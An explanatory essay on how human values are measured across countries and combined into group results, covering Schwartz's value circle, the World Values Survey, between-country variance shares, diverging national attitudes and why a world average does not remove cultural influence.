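# Combining human values across cultures, and whether values explain political disagreement

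## What does it mean to combine the values of many people?

Value aggregation means combining the values of many individuals into one result that represents the group. The rule for combining them can be an average, a vote, a sum or something more elaborate. Psychologists and sociologists measure what people in different countries care about. Economists and political theorists study the rules that turn many rankings into one, a field called social choice theory. Philosophers ask what authority the result would have over people who disagree with it.

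The question matters in practice. Drafters of a human rights declaration need a list that delegates from very different religious and political traditions will sign. The European Union's treaty lists common values, and the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* treats that list as a research subject in its own right. Legislators in the US Congress and the European Parliament often cite survey findings about values, according to the Institute for Social Research's *U.S. participation in the 8th wave of the World Values Survey* (a funding proposal, so not a neutral source). Designers of AI systems face the question when they decide whose judgements a system should learn from.

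Much of the difficulty comes from culture, meaning what people acquire from the society or group they live in, including its norms, institutions and religion. Researchers mostly compare countries, which only roughly correspond to cultures.

### Values, attitudes, preferences and beliefs

People arguing about "values" often confuse four different things. The American debate over foreign aid is a good case for distinguishing them, because pollsters have asked about it for decades.

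A factual belief is a view about the world that evidence could in principle show to be true or false. For example, Americans typically guess that foreign aid takes 20 to 25 percent of the federal budget, but the true share is about 1 percent or less. *Budgetary Illusions* (Goldberg and Woodworth, 2026) finds the same error in surveys across more than three decades.

A preference is a ranking of options, here larger and smaller aid budgets. When pollsters ask what share of the budget *should* go to aid, the median answer is about 10 percent. Goldberg and Woodworth's data on this end in 2010, but Voice of the People's *US Spending on Foreign Aid* gives the same median for February 2025.

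An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing, which can be as small as a mosquito in the bedroom or as broad as capitalism (Hanel, Foad and Maio, *Attitudes and Values*, 2021). American attitudes to foreign aid have been fairly hostile. *Two Thirds Believe Dissolving USAID Will Lead to More Illness and Death* (2025), a release from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that 58 percent of adults said the country was spending "too much" on foreign aid.

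Someone who guesses 25 percent, wants 10 percent and says "too much" has a negative attitude to present spending but a preference for ten times as much of it. They can hold both views because they are wrong about how much is spent now. After KFF told its respondents the true figure, the share saying "too much" fell from 58 to 34 percent.

A basic value is a broad goal, such as security or freedom, that guides a person in many situations. *Taking Foreign Policy Personally* (2015), a study of a national sample of Americans, connects such values to beliefs about foreign policy. But a value alone doesn't determine a person's view on foreign aid. Someone who puts security first may want the money kept at home or spent abroad to stop epidemics before they arrive, depending on what they believe aid does.

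The disagreement that remains after the correction may not come only from values. In the KFF poll, half of Republicans and 15 percent of Democrats still said "too much" after learning the true figure, but the parties also disagreed about other facts. By April 2026, after the Trump administration had cut aid, KFF (2026) found that 86 percent of Democrats thought the changes had harmed health in developing countries, against 30 percent of Republicans, while 66 percent of Republicans thought they had helped the budget deficit. Party loyalty may matter as well. Goldberg and Woodworth found that among people who first said "too much", Democrats and Republicans kept that view at roughly similar rates in 2000. By 2025, 62 percent of the Republicans in this group kept it, compared with only 34 percent of the Democrats. We can't tell from this kind of poll whether values, loyalties or the membership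 of the parties changed in between.

### How researchers measure values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz built the most widely used scheme. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, written for the European Social Survey, he derives ten basic values from three requirements of human life: biological needs, coordination with others, and the survival and welfare of groups. He arranges the ten values in a circle. The table lists them in order around it, so universalism, in the last row, is next to self-direction, in the first.

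| Value | Central goal | Region of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
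| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that might upset or harm others | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people close to one | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people, and of nature | Self-transcendence |

Neighbouring values on the circle are easy to pursue together, while those on opposite sides conflict. There are two main oppositions. Openness to change conflicts with conservation, because seeking novelty tends to erode old customs. Self-enhancement conflicts with self-transcendence, because pursuing one's own success leaves less room for helping others. The values blend into one another like the colours on a colour wheel, so the boundaries between them are a matter of convenience. Researchers have divided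 the circle into as few as two parts and as many as nineteen.

Researchers measure these values by showing people short portraits of imaginary people, rather than asking them to name their values. One portrait begins, "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her." Respondents rate how similar this person is to themselves, choosing one of six answers from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". A high similarity rating for this portrait counts towards self-direction. The version that Schwartz proposed has 21 portraits, two for each value except universalism, which has three, and takes five or six minutes.

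Some people say that nearly every portrait resembles them, while others say this of only a few. Researchers therefore often subtract each person's average answer before comparing people, which leaves the *relative* importance of the ten values. Schwartz also argues for using relative importance because trade-offs between values guide people's choices. Most choices serve some values at the expense of others. Going to church, for example, may express tradition and conformity at the expense of hedonism.

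Adding up people's value scores raises two problems. The first is that the same score may not indicate the same strength of a value in every culture. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested a newer questionnaire on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups and found that almost all the values had the same meaning across groups. But they did not expect the questionnaire to pass the stricter test of whether scores indicate the same strength everywhere, and they warn that comparisons of averages between cultures can be biased if it doesn't. A worldwide average depends on the same condition. The second problem is that values are abstract, and people interpret them differently. Hanel and colleagues report that when people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom were asked to think of situations that involve equality, some thought of treating their children alike, some of equal pay for women and some of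 ending racism, while only Indians mentioned caste. A high average score for equality may therefore hide disagreement about what equality requires.

The other main instrument is the World Values Survey. Its researchers have interviewed people in waves since 1981, in more than 120 countries, and planned an eighth wave for 2024 to 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*. The latest complete data, which the project shares with the European Values Study, cover more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions.

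The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed the survey's best-known product, a map with two axes. *Inglehart's values*, from the Institute for Futures Studies, gives the wording of the ten questions used to build them. The axis from traditional to secular-rational values uses answers about the importance of God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority and the qualities children should learn. The axis from survival to self-expression values uses answers about happiness, signing petitions, homosexuality, trust in other people and the most important goals for the country. In *Exploring the Unknown* (2005), Inglehart and Welzel describe societies at the survival end as concerned with economic and physical security, low in trust and wary of outsiders. Societies at the self-expression end care more about tolerance, well-being and quality of life.

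Each country appears on the map as a single point, the mean of its respondents' answers. Inglehart and Welzel (2010), in *Changing Mass Priorities*, grant that national means "tell only part of the story", but argue that they are the most important part for comparing societies. The two axes captured over half of the differences *between countries* on a large set of questions. That is a lot for two numbers, but the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) overstates it by saying that human belief systems "boil down to" these two dimensions.

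By the definitions above, the map also mixes basic values with other things. A view on abortion is an attitude, signing a petition is an action, and whether most people can be trusted is close to a factual belief. Schwartz objects to inferring values from single opinions because opinions change with circumstances. In the survey, choosing "fighting rising prices" as a national goal counts as materialist. When other researchers replaced that option with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially, and which wording produced more of them depended on whether the country had inflation or unemployment. Inglehart and Welzel can answer that countries' relative positions hardly change from one survey wave to the next, with correlations above 0.9 on both axes. The map may therefore place countries consistently but still be a poor way to find out what a given person values.

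### Five rules, five results

Suppose people's values have been measured perfectly and only need to be combined. Five imaginary people, A to E, score five of Schwartz's values from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Bold type marks the winner under each rule.

| Value | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Median | First choices | Weighted mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
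| Universalism | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | **4.4** | 4 | 1 | 3.7 | 3 |
| Security | 5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3.6 | **5** | 1 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Tradition | 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3.8 | 3 | **2** | 2.9 | 2 |
| Self-direction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2.8 | 2 | 1 | **4.4** | 1 |
| Benevolence | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.2 | 4 | 0 | 4.1 | **4** |

The *mean* for each value is the sum of its five scores divided by five, and universalism has the highest mean. The full column of means is the group's average profile. None of the five people ranks the values in the same order as this profile.

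The *median* is the middle score when the five are sorted by size. Security wins, although C and E reject it outright, because the median doesn't depend on how far below the middle a score lies.

In a *vote*, each person names one favourite. Tradition wins with two votes out of five, and the other three people hardly care for it. (Votes in which people rank all the options have paradoxes of their own.)

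A *weighted sum* multiplies each person's scores by a weight before adding them. If E represents a country with six times the population of each of the others, E's scores count six times. Dividing the sum by the total weight of ten gives the figures in the table. Self-direction, which ranked last under the plain mean, now ranks first.

The last rule is to *keep only what all share*. If everybody must give a value at least a 4, only benevolence qualifies, and it is nobody's first choice. The result depends heavily on the threshold. Lowering it to 3 adds universalism, while raising it to 5 leaves no values at all.

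So the same twenty-five numbers support five different answers about what this group values most, and the numbers can't show which rule is right. Real studies also have to choose a rule, and they usually report the choice in a footnote. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) averaged over nations and gave each nation equal weight because they wanted to compare nations. Under that rule, one resident of a country of a million people counts as much as a thousand residents of a country of a billion. When they weighted eight world regions equally instead, the order of the values among schoolteachers stayed the same. The choice of weights can therefore matter little in practice, though this check did not weight nations by population.

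All five rules also use people's answers as given. Some philosophers and AI researchers would rather combine what people *would* value if they knew more and had reflected longer, but they would still need to choose a rule for combining those values.

### Three claims about human values

People who speak of "human values" as a single thing often assume that pooling everyone's values cancels out cultural differences, as averaging can cancel out errors in measurement. If a thousand people guess the weight of an ox, some guess too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancel in the average. For values, the equivalent of the ox's true weight would be the values people would hold without any cultural influence. No survey observes those values, and it is an open question whether cultures scatter around them the way guesses scatter around the ox's weight.

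A more modest claim is that one fixed list can represent human values. Whether it can depends largely on whether the list only names values or also ranks them. People everywhere might recognise Schwartz's ten values but rank them differently, in which case the list would name values they share, but no single ranking would represent everyone's priorities.

The third claim is that political opponents disagree because their background values differ. Establishing this for a dispute over foreign aid would require showing that the two sides differ in their basic values, and that those values shape their political positions, since the influence could also run the other way. It would also require showing that the disagreement would remain after both sides corrected every relevant factual belief. Beliefs about the size of the aid budget are only the easiest of these to check.

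## How much do values differ between cultures and religions?

Differences in basic values between cultures are mostly small, which makes it easier to accept the idea that pooling everyone's values cancels out culture. People within a country differ from one another far more than countries do, and most countries rank Schwartz's ten values in much the same order. Countries differ considerably more in their attitudes to religion and sex, and they have moved apart on several of these attitudes since the 1980s.

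### The between-group share

Researchers express the size of such differences as a share of all the variation in people's answers. They measure variation as variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The variance of a whole population splits into two parts: that of the group averages around the overall average, and that of individuals around the average of their own group. The between-group share is

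*variance between groups ÷ (variance between groups + variance within groups).*

Suppose two countries of equal size average 4 and 5 on some value, and the variance inside each is 1. Each average lies half a point from the overall average of 4.5, so the variance between the countries is 0.5 squared, or 0.25. The total variance is therefore 1.25, and the share between countries is 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20 percent. Psychologists call this share the intraclass correlation. It ranges from 0 percent, where knowing people's country doesn't help predict their answers, to 100 percent, where everyone in a country answers alike and all the variation is between countries.

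Geneticists have a closely related measure, the fixation index or F<sub>ST</sub>, for how far populations differ in their genes, and social scientists have borrowed it for survey answers. It has the advantage of working for questions whose answers have no natural order. The economists Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2015), in *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity*, build it from the chance that two randomly chosen people give different answers. They work out this chance for the whole population and again for pairs from the same group. F<sub>ST</sub> is the proportion by which the chance falls:

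*F<sub>ST</sub> = (disagreement overall − disagreement within groups) ÷ disagreement overall.*

*Breakdowns of social consensus* (2016), by the same economists, illustrates F<sub>ST</sub> by asking whether children should be obedient in two ethnic groups, the Amhara and the Oromo. F<sub>ST</sub> is 0 if two thirds of each group say yes, and 1 if all the Amhara say yes and all the Oromo say no.

Between those extremes the index is lower than most people would guess. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another group of equal size say yes. Two people drawn from the whole population disagree 50 percent of the time, and two people from the same group disagree 48 percent of the time. F<sub>ST</sub> is therefore 0.02 ÷ 0.50, or 4 percent, although a gap of 20 points would count as large in any opinion poll. When two equal groups lie equally far on either side of 50 percent, F<sub>ST</sub>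 is the square of the gap. An F<sub>ST</sub> of 10 percent then means that one group splits about 66 to 34 in favour and the other about 66 to 34 against.

### Most variation lies within countries

The broadest test for basic values is *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011). Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement about value priorities across countries, and they conclude that strong claims about culture determining values are wrong. Values to do with autonomy, close relationships and competence were both highly important and widely agreed on. The study combined three datasets that measure values in different ways. In the first, 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries rated how important each value was as a guiding principle in their lives. The second uses Schwartz's portraits, with representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European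 countries. The third comes from the World Values Survey and covers 84,887 people in 62 countries.

If a culture is a system of meanings that its members share, then people within a country should agree on a cultural value, and countries should differ on it. Conformity was the only value that seemed to fit this pattern.

Desmet and colleagues used a broader set of questions, taking every suitable one from the World Values Survey and its European sister survey. These questions cover attitudes, preferences and beliefs as well as basic values. Differences between countries accounted for 7.4 percent of the variation across the 76 countries studied. Differences between ethnic groups accounted for only 1.2 percent of the variation within a country, on average. This share was highest in India, but even there it was below 7.4 percent.

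Ethnicity still helped to predict the answers to 43 percent of the questions, where chance alone would produce 5 percent, but it didn't predict them well. Age, sex, education and income together explained 2.7 percent of the variation in a typical question, and adding ethnicity raised this to 4.1 percent. Across all 76 countries, the correlation between ethnic diversity and diversity of answers was close to zero. Two randomly chosen people disagree relatively often in Germany and South Korea, which are ethnically fairly homogeneous, and relatively rarely in Pakistan and Egypt, which have more ethnic variety by the economists' measure.

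Some estimates are higher. The survey of earlier work in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* includes F<sub>ST</sub> values of 10 to 20 percent for pairwise comparisons of the United States or China with other countries. Others are lower. *A New Way to Look at the Data* compares groups defined by sex, age, education, income, country and religious denomination on 22 variables, and the answers of any two groups overlapped by 93 percent on average. For two bell-shaped distributions, that much overlap means a between-group share of less than 1 percent. But the average includes comparisons between men and women and between age groups, so it is a poor guide to differences between countries.

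*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies based on Geert Hofstede's work and found that about 80 percent of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. This may be the most cited figure on the question. Hofstede described national cultures by four sets of work-related values, which were acceptance of unequal power, individualism, competitiveness (which he called masculinity) and discomfort with uncertainty. Depending on the set, 16 to 21 percent of the variation lay between the 32 countries and regions in the analysis.

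Each data point was the average of a whole sample, though people often read the result as a statement about individuals. Averaging removes most of the differences among the people in a sample, so the remaining 80 percent is variation between *samples* from the same country, such as students and managers, or people surveyed in the 1980s and in the 2000s. The country share is probably smaller for individuals. Taras and colleagues mention that Hofstede put it at 4.2 percent of the variance in his respondents' answers.

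### A ranking that most countries share

Even if differences between countries account for only a small share of the variation in values, countries may disagree about which values matter most. Schwartz and Bardi compared value ratings from adults in 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and about 19,000 students in 54. Benevolence ranked first in all three groups, followed by self-direction and universalism. Security, conformity, achievement and hedonism ranked in the middle, in varying order. Stimulation and tradition ranked below them, and power was always last.

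To see how well this order fits each nation, Schwartz and Bardi correlated the nation's ten average scores with those of all the other nations. A correlation of 1 would mean an identical pattern. The mean was 0.92 for the adults, 0.90 for the teachers and 0.91 for the students. The choice of questions seems to matter little, because when they randomly split the questionnaire into halves twenty times, the two halves gave similar results, with an average correlation of 0.82. They suggest that benevolence comes first because no group can survive without cooperation among people who depend on each other daily.

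Groups whose average value profiles are highly correlated can still differ in real ways. The teachers' and students' average profiles correlated at 0.93, but the two groups differed reliably on eight of the ten values, mostly in expected ways. For example, teachers gave more weight to security and tradition, and students gave more to hedonism and stimulation.

The main exception is sub-Saharan Africa. The mean correlation with the worldwide pattern was 0.80 for African teachers and 0.73 for African students. Every black African sample ranked conformity first and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. These samples correlated above 0.9 with one another, so they seem to share a distinct ranking. Students in Fiji and the Philippines had a similar one. Poor measurement may explain part of the difference from the worldwide pattern, because the questionnaire worked less well in a few places,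 including Nigeria and Uganda.

The thirteen adult samples can't settle the matter. The only African sample consisted of employed white people in Midrand, South Africa, and it fitted the worldwide pattern better than any other. The Chinese sample consisted of factory workers in Shanghai. The common ranking is well supported for teachers and students on most continents, but there is the least evidence from the region that seems to depart from it.

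### Could the surveys hide larger differences?

The habit of rating nearly everything highly, called a response style, can also differ between countries. Schwartz and Bardi removed this difference by shifting each sample's average rating to the same midpoint. After this correction, no country can score high on everything, even if its people really do care more about values in general.

Another possible distortion makes differences look too small. When a questionnaire asks a Japanese woman how important tradition is to her, she may compare herself with other Japanese people, while a Swede compares herself with other Swedes. Both may then describe themselves as average, even if Japan and Sweden really differ. Researchers call this a reference-group effect. Fischer and Schwartz ruled out both this effect and response styles as explanations of their results. Surveys also find large gaps between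 countries on some topics, so the effect can't be hiding every national difference. But people compare themselves with their neighbours less when asked whether divorce is justifiable than when asked whether they are traditional, so the effect could be stronger for basic values than for attitudes.

Random error is harder to remove. People misread questions, tick the wrong box or would answer differently next week, and all of this counts as variation within countries. If half the variance in answers to a question is random error, a true between-country share of 20 percent shows up as 10 percent. The effect is smaller for scores that average several questions. Between-country shares for single questions, including most of those from the World Values Survey, are probably too low.

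A different objection is that countries are the wrong units for comparing values. Colonial borders split some peoples and combined others, and a large country may contain several cultures. Taras and colleagues found that seven broad occupational categories accounted for about half of the variation in acceptance of unequal power, far more than 32 countries did. Occupation also accounted for more of the variation in individualism than country did, but less of the variation in competitiveness. The researchers conclude that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away.

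The same caveat about sample averages applies here. A sample of managers differs from a sample of factory workers much more predictably than one manager differs from one worker. Taras and colleagues also report that national wealth, corruption and economic freedom sort samples better than country does. This is weaker evidence against grouping by country than it seems, since everybody in a country shares its level of corruption at any one time. Such measures have an advantage in data that span decades because they can change while the country label stays the same.

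The topics that vary most in the World Values Survey are nearly the same whether we group answers by town, region, country or large cultural zone. Schwartz defends national averages as a guide to the culture that surrounds people, but using them that way is different from using them to guess what one person values.

### Religion, sex and family

The between-country share depends heavily on the topic. The table combines the two figures from Desmet and colleagues with shares for several topics in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which covers 59 countries in the version used here. The last column shows how two groups of equal size would answer a yes-or-no question if they differed by that share. For example, "64 to 36" means that 64 percent of one group and 36 percent of the other would say yes. The rows use slightly different measures, so small differences between rows mean little.

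| Topic | Groups compared | Between-group share | Equivalent split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad mix of questions | Ethnic groups within a country | 1.2% | 55 to 45 |
| Broad mix of questions | Countries | 7.4% | 64 to 36 |
| Science and technology | Countries | 9% | 65 to 35 |
| The economy | Countries | 13% | 68 to 32 |
| Migration | Countries | 17% | 71 to 29 |
| Religion | Countries | 26% | 75 to 25 |
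| Sexuality | Countries | 31% | 78 to 22 |

Even on sexuality, views vary more within countries than between them. But if 78% of one group and 22% of another support something, the majorities of the two groups still firmly disagree.

According to the preprint *Religion and global cultural diversity*, the importance people give to religion varies five to ten times more across countries than the importance they give to family, politics or work. Religion also produced the largest differences when people chose which qualities children should learn.

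Nearly everyone everywhere says family is important, and the qualities that people want in children, taken together, vary little between countries. But people in different countries disagree about divorce, abortion and how obedient a child should be. Most questions on these topics measure attitudes rather than basic values. Two mothers in different countries may both care most about the welfare of those close to them, but disagree about whether a gay son should marry.

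In *Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries* (2021), White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan applied the fixation index to religious groups in the World Values Survey. The sample was 243,118 people in 88 countries, surveyed between 2005 and 2019, according to *Religion binds people culturally across geographic borders*, a release from the London School of Economics. People who shared a world religion resembled each other more than people who didn't, both within a country and across borders. Christians, Jews and Buddhists were similar to non-religious people in many respects, while Hindus, Druze and people who practise ancestor worship were very different from them.

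Comparisons between countries suggest that shared religion is linked to similar values, and that shared history, language or wealth doesn't fully explain the link. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found that countries with similar religious make-up had more similar values even after they allowed for wealth, location, inequality and political rights. The link was weaker than the one with wealth, with a standardised strength of 0.15 in the most recent survey wave, against 0.59 for similar income per head.

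### Many small differences add up

Differences between cultures can matter even if they account for only 5 or 10 percent of the variation in values. Geneticists have argued over the same point. In 1972, as Desmet and colleagues recall, Richard Lewontin pointed out that differences between races make up a very small part of human genetic variation, and he questioned whether the concept of race was valid. A. W. F. Edwards and others replied that a small part can still matter. For survey answers, their argument depends on looking at many questions at once.

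Imagine two groups of equal size and a question on which the between-group share is 10 percent. Scores follow a bell curve in both groups, with the same spread. The two averages then lie a third of a standard deviation above and below the midpoint between them, the standard deviation being the usual measure of spread within a group. Someone who has to guess a stranger's group from this one score should pick the higher-scoring group whenever the score is above the midpoint. The guess will be right about 63 percent of the time, which is not much better than tossing a coin. (For a yes-or-no question the figure is 66 percent.)

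If we add up the scores on 25 such questions, and the answers are independent within each group, the gap between the group averages becomes 25 times as large. The spread of individual totals grows only fivefold, the square root of 25, because a person's high scores on some questions offset low scores on others. The gap is therefore five times as large relative to the spread, and the guess is now right about 95 percent of the time.

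Real answers are correlated, though. Someone who disapproves of divorce is likely to disapprove of abortion, so the second answer adds less information. If every pair of questions correlates at 0.1 within the groups, the simple sum of 25 answers identifies the right group 82 percent of the time, and even an unlimited number of similar questions would not raise that above 85 percent. Accuracy also depends on the starting share. At 1.2 percent, the average for ethnic groups, 25 independent questions would identify the right group only 71 percent of the time.

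The fixation index can also understate how distinct two groups are. Desmet and colleagues show this with a question that has four possible answers. Half of one group choose the first answer and half the second, while the other group divides equally between the third and the fourth. No member of one group agrees with any member of the other, but F<sub>ST</sub> is only 33 percent because people also disagree so much within each group. The economists checked their results with another index that doesn't have this weakness, and it ranked countries almost identically, so the problem seems to be rare in actual surveys.

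So cultures can have recognisable patterns of values even though no single value separates them well. But a culture's pattern is a poor guide to one member's view on a given question, and the small shares are the right numbers for judging how well culture predicts that view.

Small differences between groups may also have large political effects. Desmet and colleagues compared how often countries were in civil war between 1945 and 1999. Ethnic diversity did not make war more likely, and diversity of values went with somewhat less of it. War was more likely where the two overlapped, meaning that ethnic groups gave different answers to the survey. In their sample, a country had about a 14 percent chance of being in a civil war in a given year, and a one-standard-deviation increase in overlap raised that by about 2 percentage points. In the published version, *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity*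 (2017), they report that public goods provision is also worse where the overlap is greater.

Civil war might itself make the values of ethnic groups diverge, and most of the wars came before the surveys. To check this, the economists repeated the analysis with only the questions on which a country's level of disagreement stays stable, with only the years after 1970, and with only respondents born before 1950. The results changed little, so this explanation is less likely but still possible.

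Later work agrees only in part. *Cultural Distance Between Subnational Regions is Associated With Higher Conflict*, a preregistered study of 95 countries available as a preprint, reports that cultural distance between *regions* of a country predicts civil conflict, corruption and weaker democracy. Distance between ethnic or religious groups mostly did not predict these problems. Guarnieri (2025), in *Cultural Distance and Ethnic Civil Conflict*, supports the ethnic explanation for Africa, where groups that are culturally further from the central government are more likely to fight for power. Because power sometimes passed from one ethnic group to another, Guarnieri could compare the same group at different distances from the government. This is better evidence about causes than a comparison of countries, but it measures cultural distance by differences in language, not values. Together, the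 three studies make it likely that cultural differences matter for conflict, but it is unclear which divisions matter most.

### Are countries growing apart?

Between 1981 and 2022, countries' average answers grew further apart on 27 of the 40 questions that every wave of the World Values Survey asked. Jackson and Medvedev found this using responses from 406,185 people in 76 countries. They put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated how widely the country averages were spread in each wave. Many social scientists had expected trade, media and economic growth to make the world's values more alike.

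Differences between countries grew most on questions about personal freedom and obedience. From the first wave to the last, the spread of country averages increased by 141 percent for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 percent for prostitution, 61 percent for euthanasia and 42 percent for the importance of obedience in children. For example, when the survey first reached each country, 39 percent of Australians and 32 percent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest surveys, 18 percent of Australians and 49 percent of Pakistanis did.

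The World Values Survey has added countries over the years, and a more varied set of countries could alone produce a growing spread. But Jackson and Medvedev found the same trend among the 18 countries that took part in at least five waves. They also found it among 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, though the increase came between the 1990s and the 2000s, with no significant change afterwards. The divergence seems to have slowed considerably. Most of the questions in the study measure attitudes, so it doesn't show that countries have moved apart on Schwartz's ten values.

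Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions on obedience, but a gap can also widen when two countries move the same way at different speeds. Between 2000 and 2020, income per head roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, while acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew by half. The gap could close once change in the West slows down if other countries are changing in the same way but later, but it will last if they are changing in different ways. On the seven questions that diverged most, the averages for Asia and Africa have stayed roughly level while those for Europe, the Americas and Oceania have risen, which is evidence against a single path for all countries. Forty years may be too short to tell, especially for countries that became rich only recently.

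Neighbouring countries have become more alike in their values. The link between geographical closeness and similar values rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh. This is on the same standardised scale as the links with wealth and religion. Rich East Asian countries such as South Korea and Singapore now resemble each other more than they resemble New Zealand or the Netherlands.

Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend in disagreement within countries, which has grown in some places and shrunk in others. They found that countries whose citizens agree with one another tend to have values further from those of the rest of the world. This holds for Sweden and Norway, where most people accept divorce and abortion, and for China and Ghana, where people agree on different things. India and South Africa are closer to the global average, partly because so many of their citizens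 disagree with each other.

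## Does averaging over all of humanity remove cultural differences?

Averaging over everyone cancels out individual quirks, but it doesn't remove culture. Influences shared by a society's members remain in that society's average, and a world average combines them in proportion to population. The world average would match the values people would hold without any culture only if the influences of all cultures happened to cancel out, and researchers can't use a survey to check whether they do.

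### What averaging does within one society

Schwartz makes the best case for averaging. He had to defend national averages against his own finding with Fischer that people differ far more within countries than between them. In *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture in Light of Empirical Findings* (2014), he treats culture as something outside individuals that puts pressure on everyone in a society. Researchers can't observe it directly but can infer it from its effects.

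Schwartz compares this to measuring an aptitude. Whether someone gets one arithmetic question right depends on their ability, but also on whether they misread a digit or practised that kind of problem last week. Over forty questions these accidents largely cancel out, so the average score mostly reflects ability. In his analogy, the people of a country are the questions and its culture is the aptitude. Each person's values depend on temperament, family and experience as well as culture, but only the culture is shared by everyone in the country.

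The arithmetic supports him. If individual deviations are independent and typically about 1 point, the average of 1,000 people is typically off by 1 ÷ √1,000, or about 0.03 points. Schwartz scores countries on egalitarianism, the degree to which a culture encourages people to treat one another as moral equals. The average over 80 countries is 4.69. The United States scores 4.68 and Spain 5.23, and this gap of 0.55 is far too large to be explained by which Spaniards and Americans filled in the questionnaire.

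Other psychologists accept the averages but explain them differently. Yamagishi (2014), in *From a Measurement Model to a Dynamic Causal Model Commentary on Schwartz*, compares the people of a country to students who share an instructor. The class average is informative because good teaching by that instructor raises it, however much the students differ in talent.

Both analogies are about one society. If we average over all the classes in the world, we learn how well students do with the teaching they get on average, but not how they would do with no teaching, which is the equivalent of the culture-free baseline.

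### Baseline, push and deviation

We can write one person's score on a value as a sum of three parts:

*score = baseline + cultural push + individual deviation.*

The baseline is the same for all human beings. The push is the same for everyone in a culture, and can be positive or negative. The deviation is whatever remains, and by definition it averages zero within each culture. A culture's average is therefore the baseline plus its push. Averaging over the whole world, with each culture counted by its share *s* of the population, gives

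*world average = baseline + (s<sub>1</sub> × push<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub> × push<sub>2</sub> + …).*

Averaging removes the individual deviations but not the pushes, so the world average equals the baseline only if the term in brackets is zero.

A hypothetical world has three cultures, and its people score a value from 0 to 10. The first culture has 50 percent of the population and an average of 7, the second 30 percent and an average of 6, and the third 20 percent and an average of 4. The world average is 3.5 + 1.8 + 0.8, or 6.1. The table shows two explanations of these numbers.

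| Culture | Share | Average | Push if the baseline is 5 | Push if the baseline is 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 7 | +2 | +0.9 |
| Second | 30% | 6 | +1 | −0.1 |
| Third | 20% | 4 | −1 | −2.1 |

Both explanations fit the data perfectly. In one, two cultures raise the value, the third lowers it, and the world average is 1.1 points too high. In the other, the pushes cancel and the second culture hardly affects its members. More respondents wouldn't help us choose, because we can always add a constant to the baseline and subtract it from every push without changing any answer. Someone can eventually weigh the ox, but there is no equivalent measurement for values.

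Schwartz's egalitarianism scores show why it can be odd to assume that cultural influences cancel out in an average. The United States scores only 0.01 away from the 80-country average. If that average were free of cultural influence, American culture would have almost no effect on how far Americans treat one another as equals. It is more natural to think that American culture does affect this, and that the result is close to what other cultures produce on average.

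The choice of weights is another problem. If each of the three cultures counts equally, the average is 5.67 instead of 6.1, and at most one of these can be the baseline. Population weights also make the average depend on birth rates, which can't determine what people would value without culture. If the first culture shrinks to 30 percent of the population and the third grows to 40 percent, the world average falls to 5.5 even though nobody's values have changed.

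The pushes would still tend to cancel, at least roughly, if each culture's push were an independent random draw, as likely to be positive as negative. The average push would then shrink with the square root of the number of cultures. But a world average that counts people equally depends heavily on India and China, which each have more than a sixth of the world's population. Averaging over all countries would therefore shrink the push only as much as averaging over about 14 equal-sized countries, so the average push would typically be about a quarter the size of a single country's.

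Countries aren't independent either. They inherit religions, languages and laws from common ancestors and copy their neighbours, so ten similar countries may amount to one cultural influence counted ten times. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, and its size depends on what researchers measure. Schwartz and Bardi found little sign of it outside Africa in how countries rank the ten basic values, since countries correlated on average only 0.01 more strongly with their own region than with the world. For the attitudes that Jackson and Medvedev studied, geographic closeness has over time become a better predictor of how similar countries are.

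These are problems of degree. A more basic one is that averaging over more cultures removes only the differences between their pushes. If most cultures push the same way, the average push isn't zero, and adding more cultures doesn't remove it.

The equation also includes a baseline for every value, but some values may not have one. People would plausibly care about their own children without being taught to, but tradition only makes sense as a value within a culture, since people without a culture would have no customs to respect.

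A world average can still help show what is unusual about a group. Schwartz and Bardi use theirs this way, as psychologists use the norms of a personality test. Teachers in Singapore, for example, gave benevolence, or devotion to the people close to them, an average rating compared with teachers elsewhere, even though they ranked it second among the ten values. They were unusual in rating security, conformity and tradition each about one standard deviation above the norm, and self-direction 1.5 standard deviations below it. This comparison works whether or not the norm is itself a product of culture.

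### Influences that most societies share

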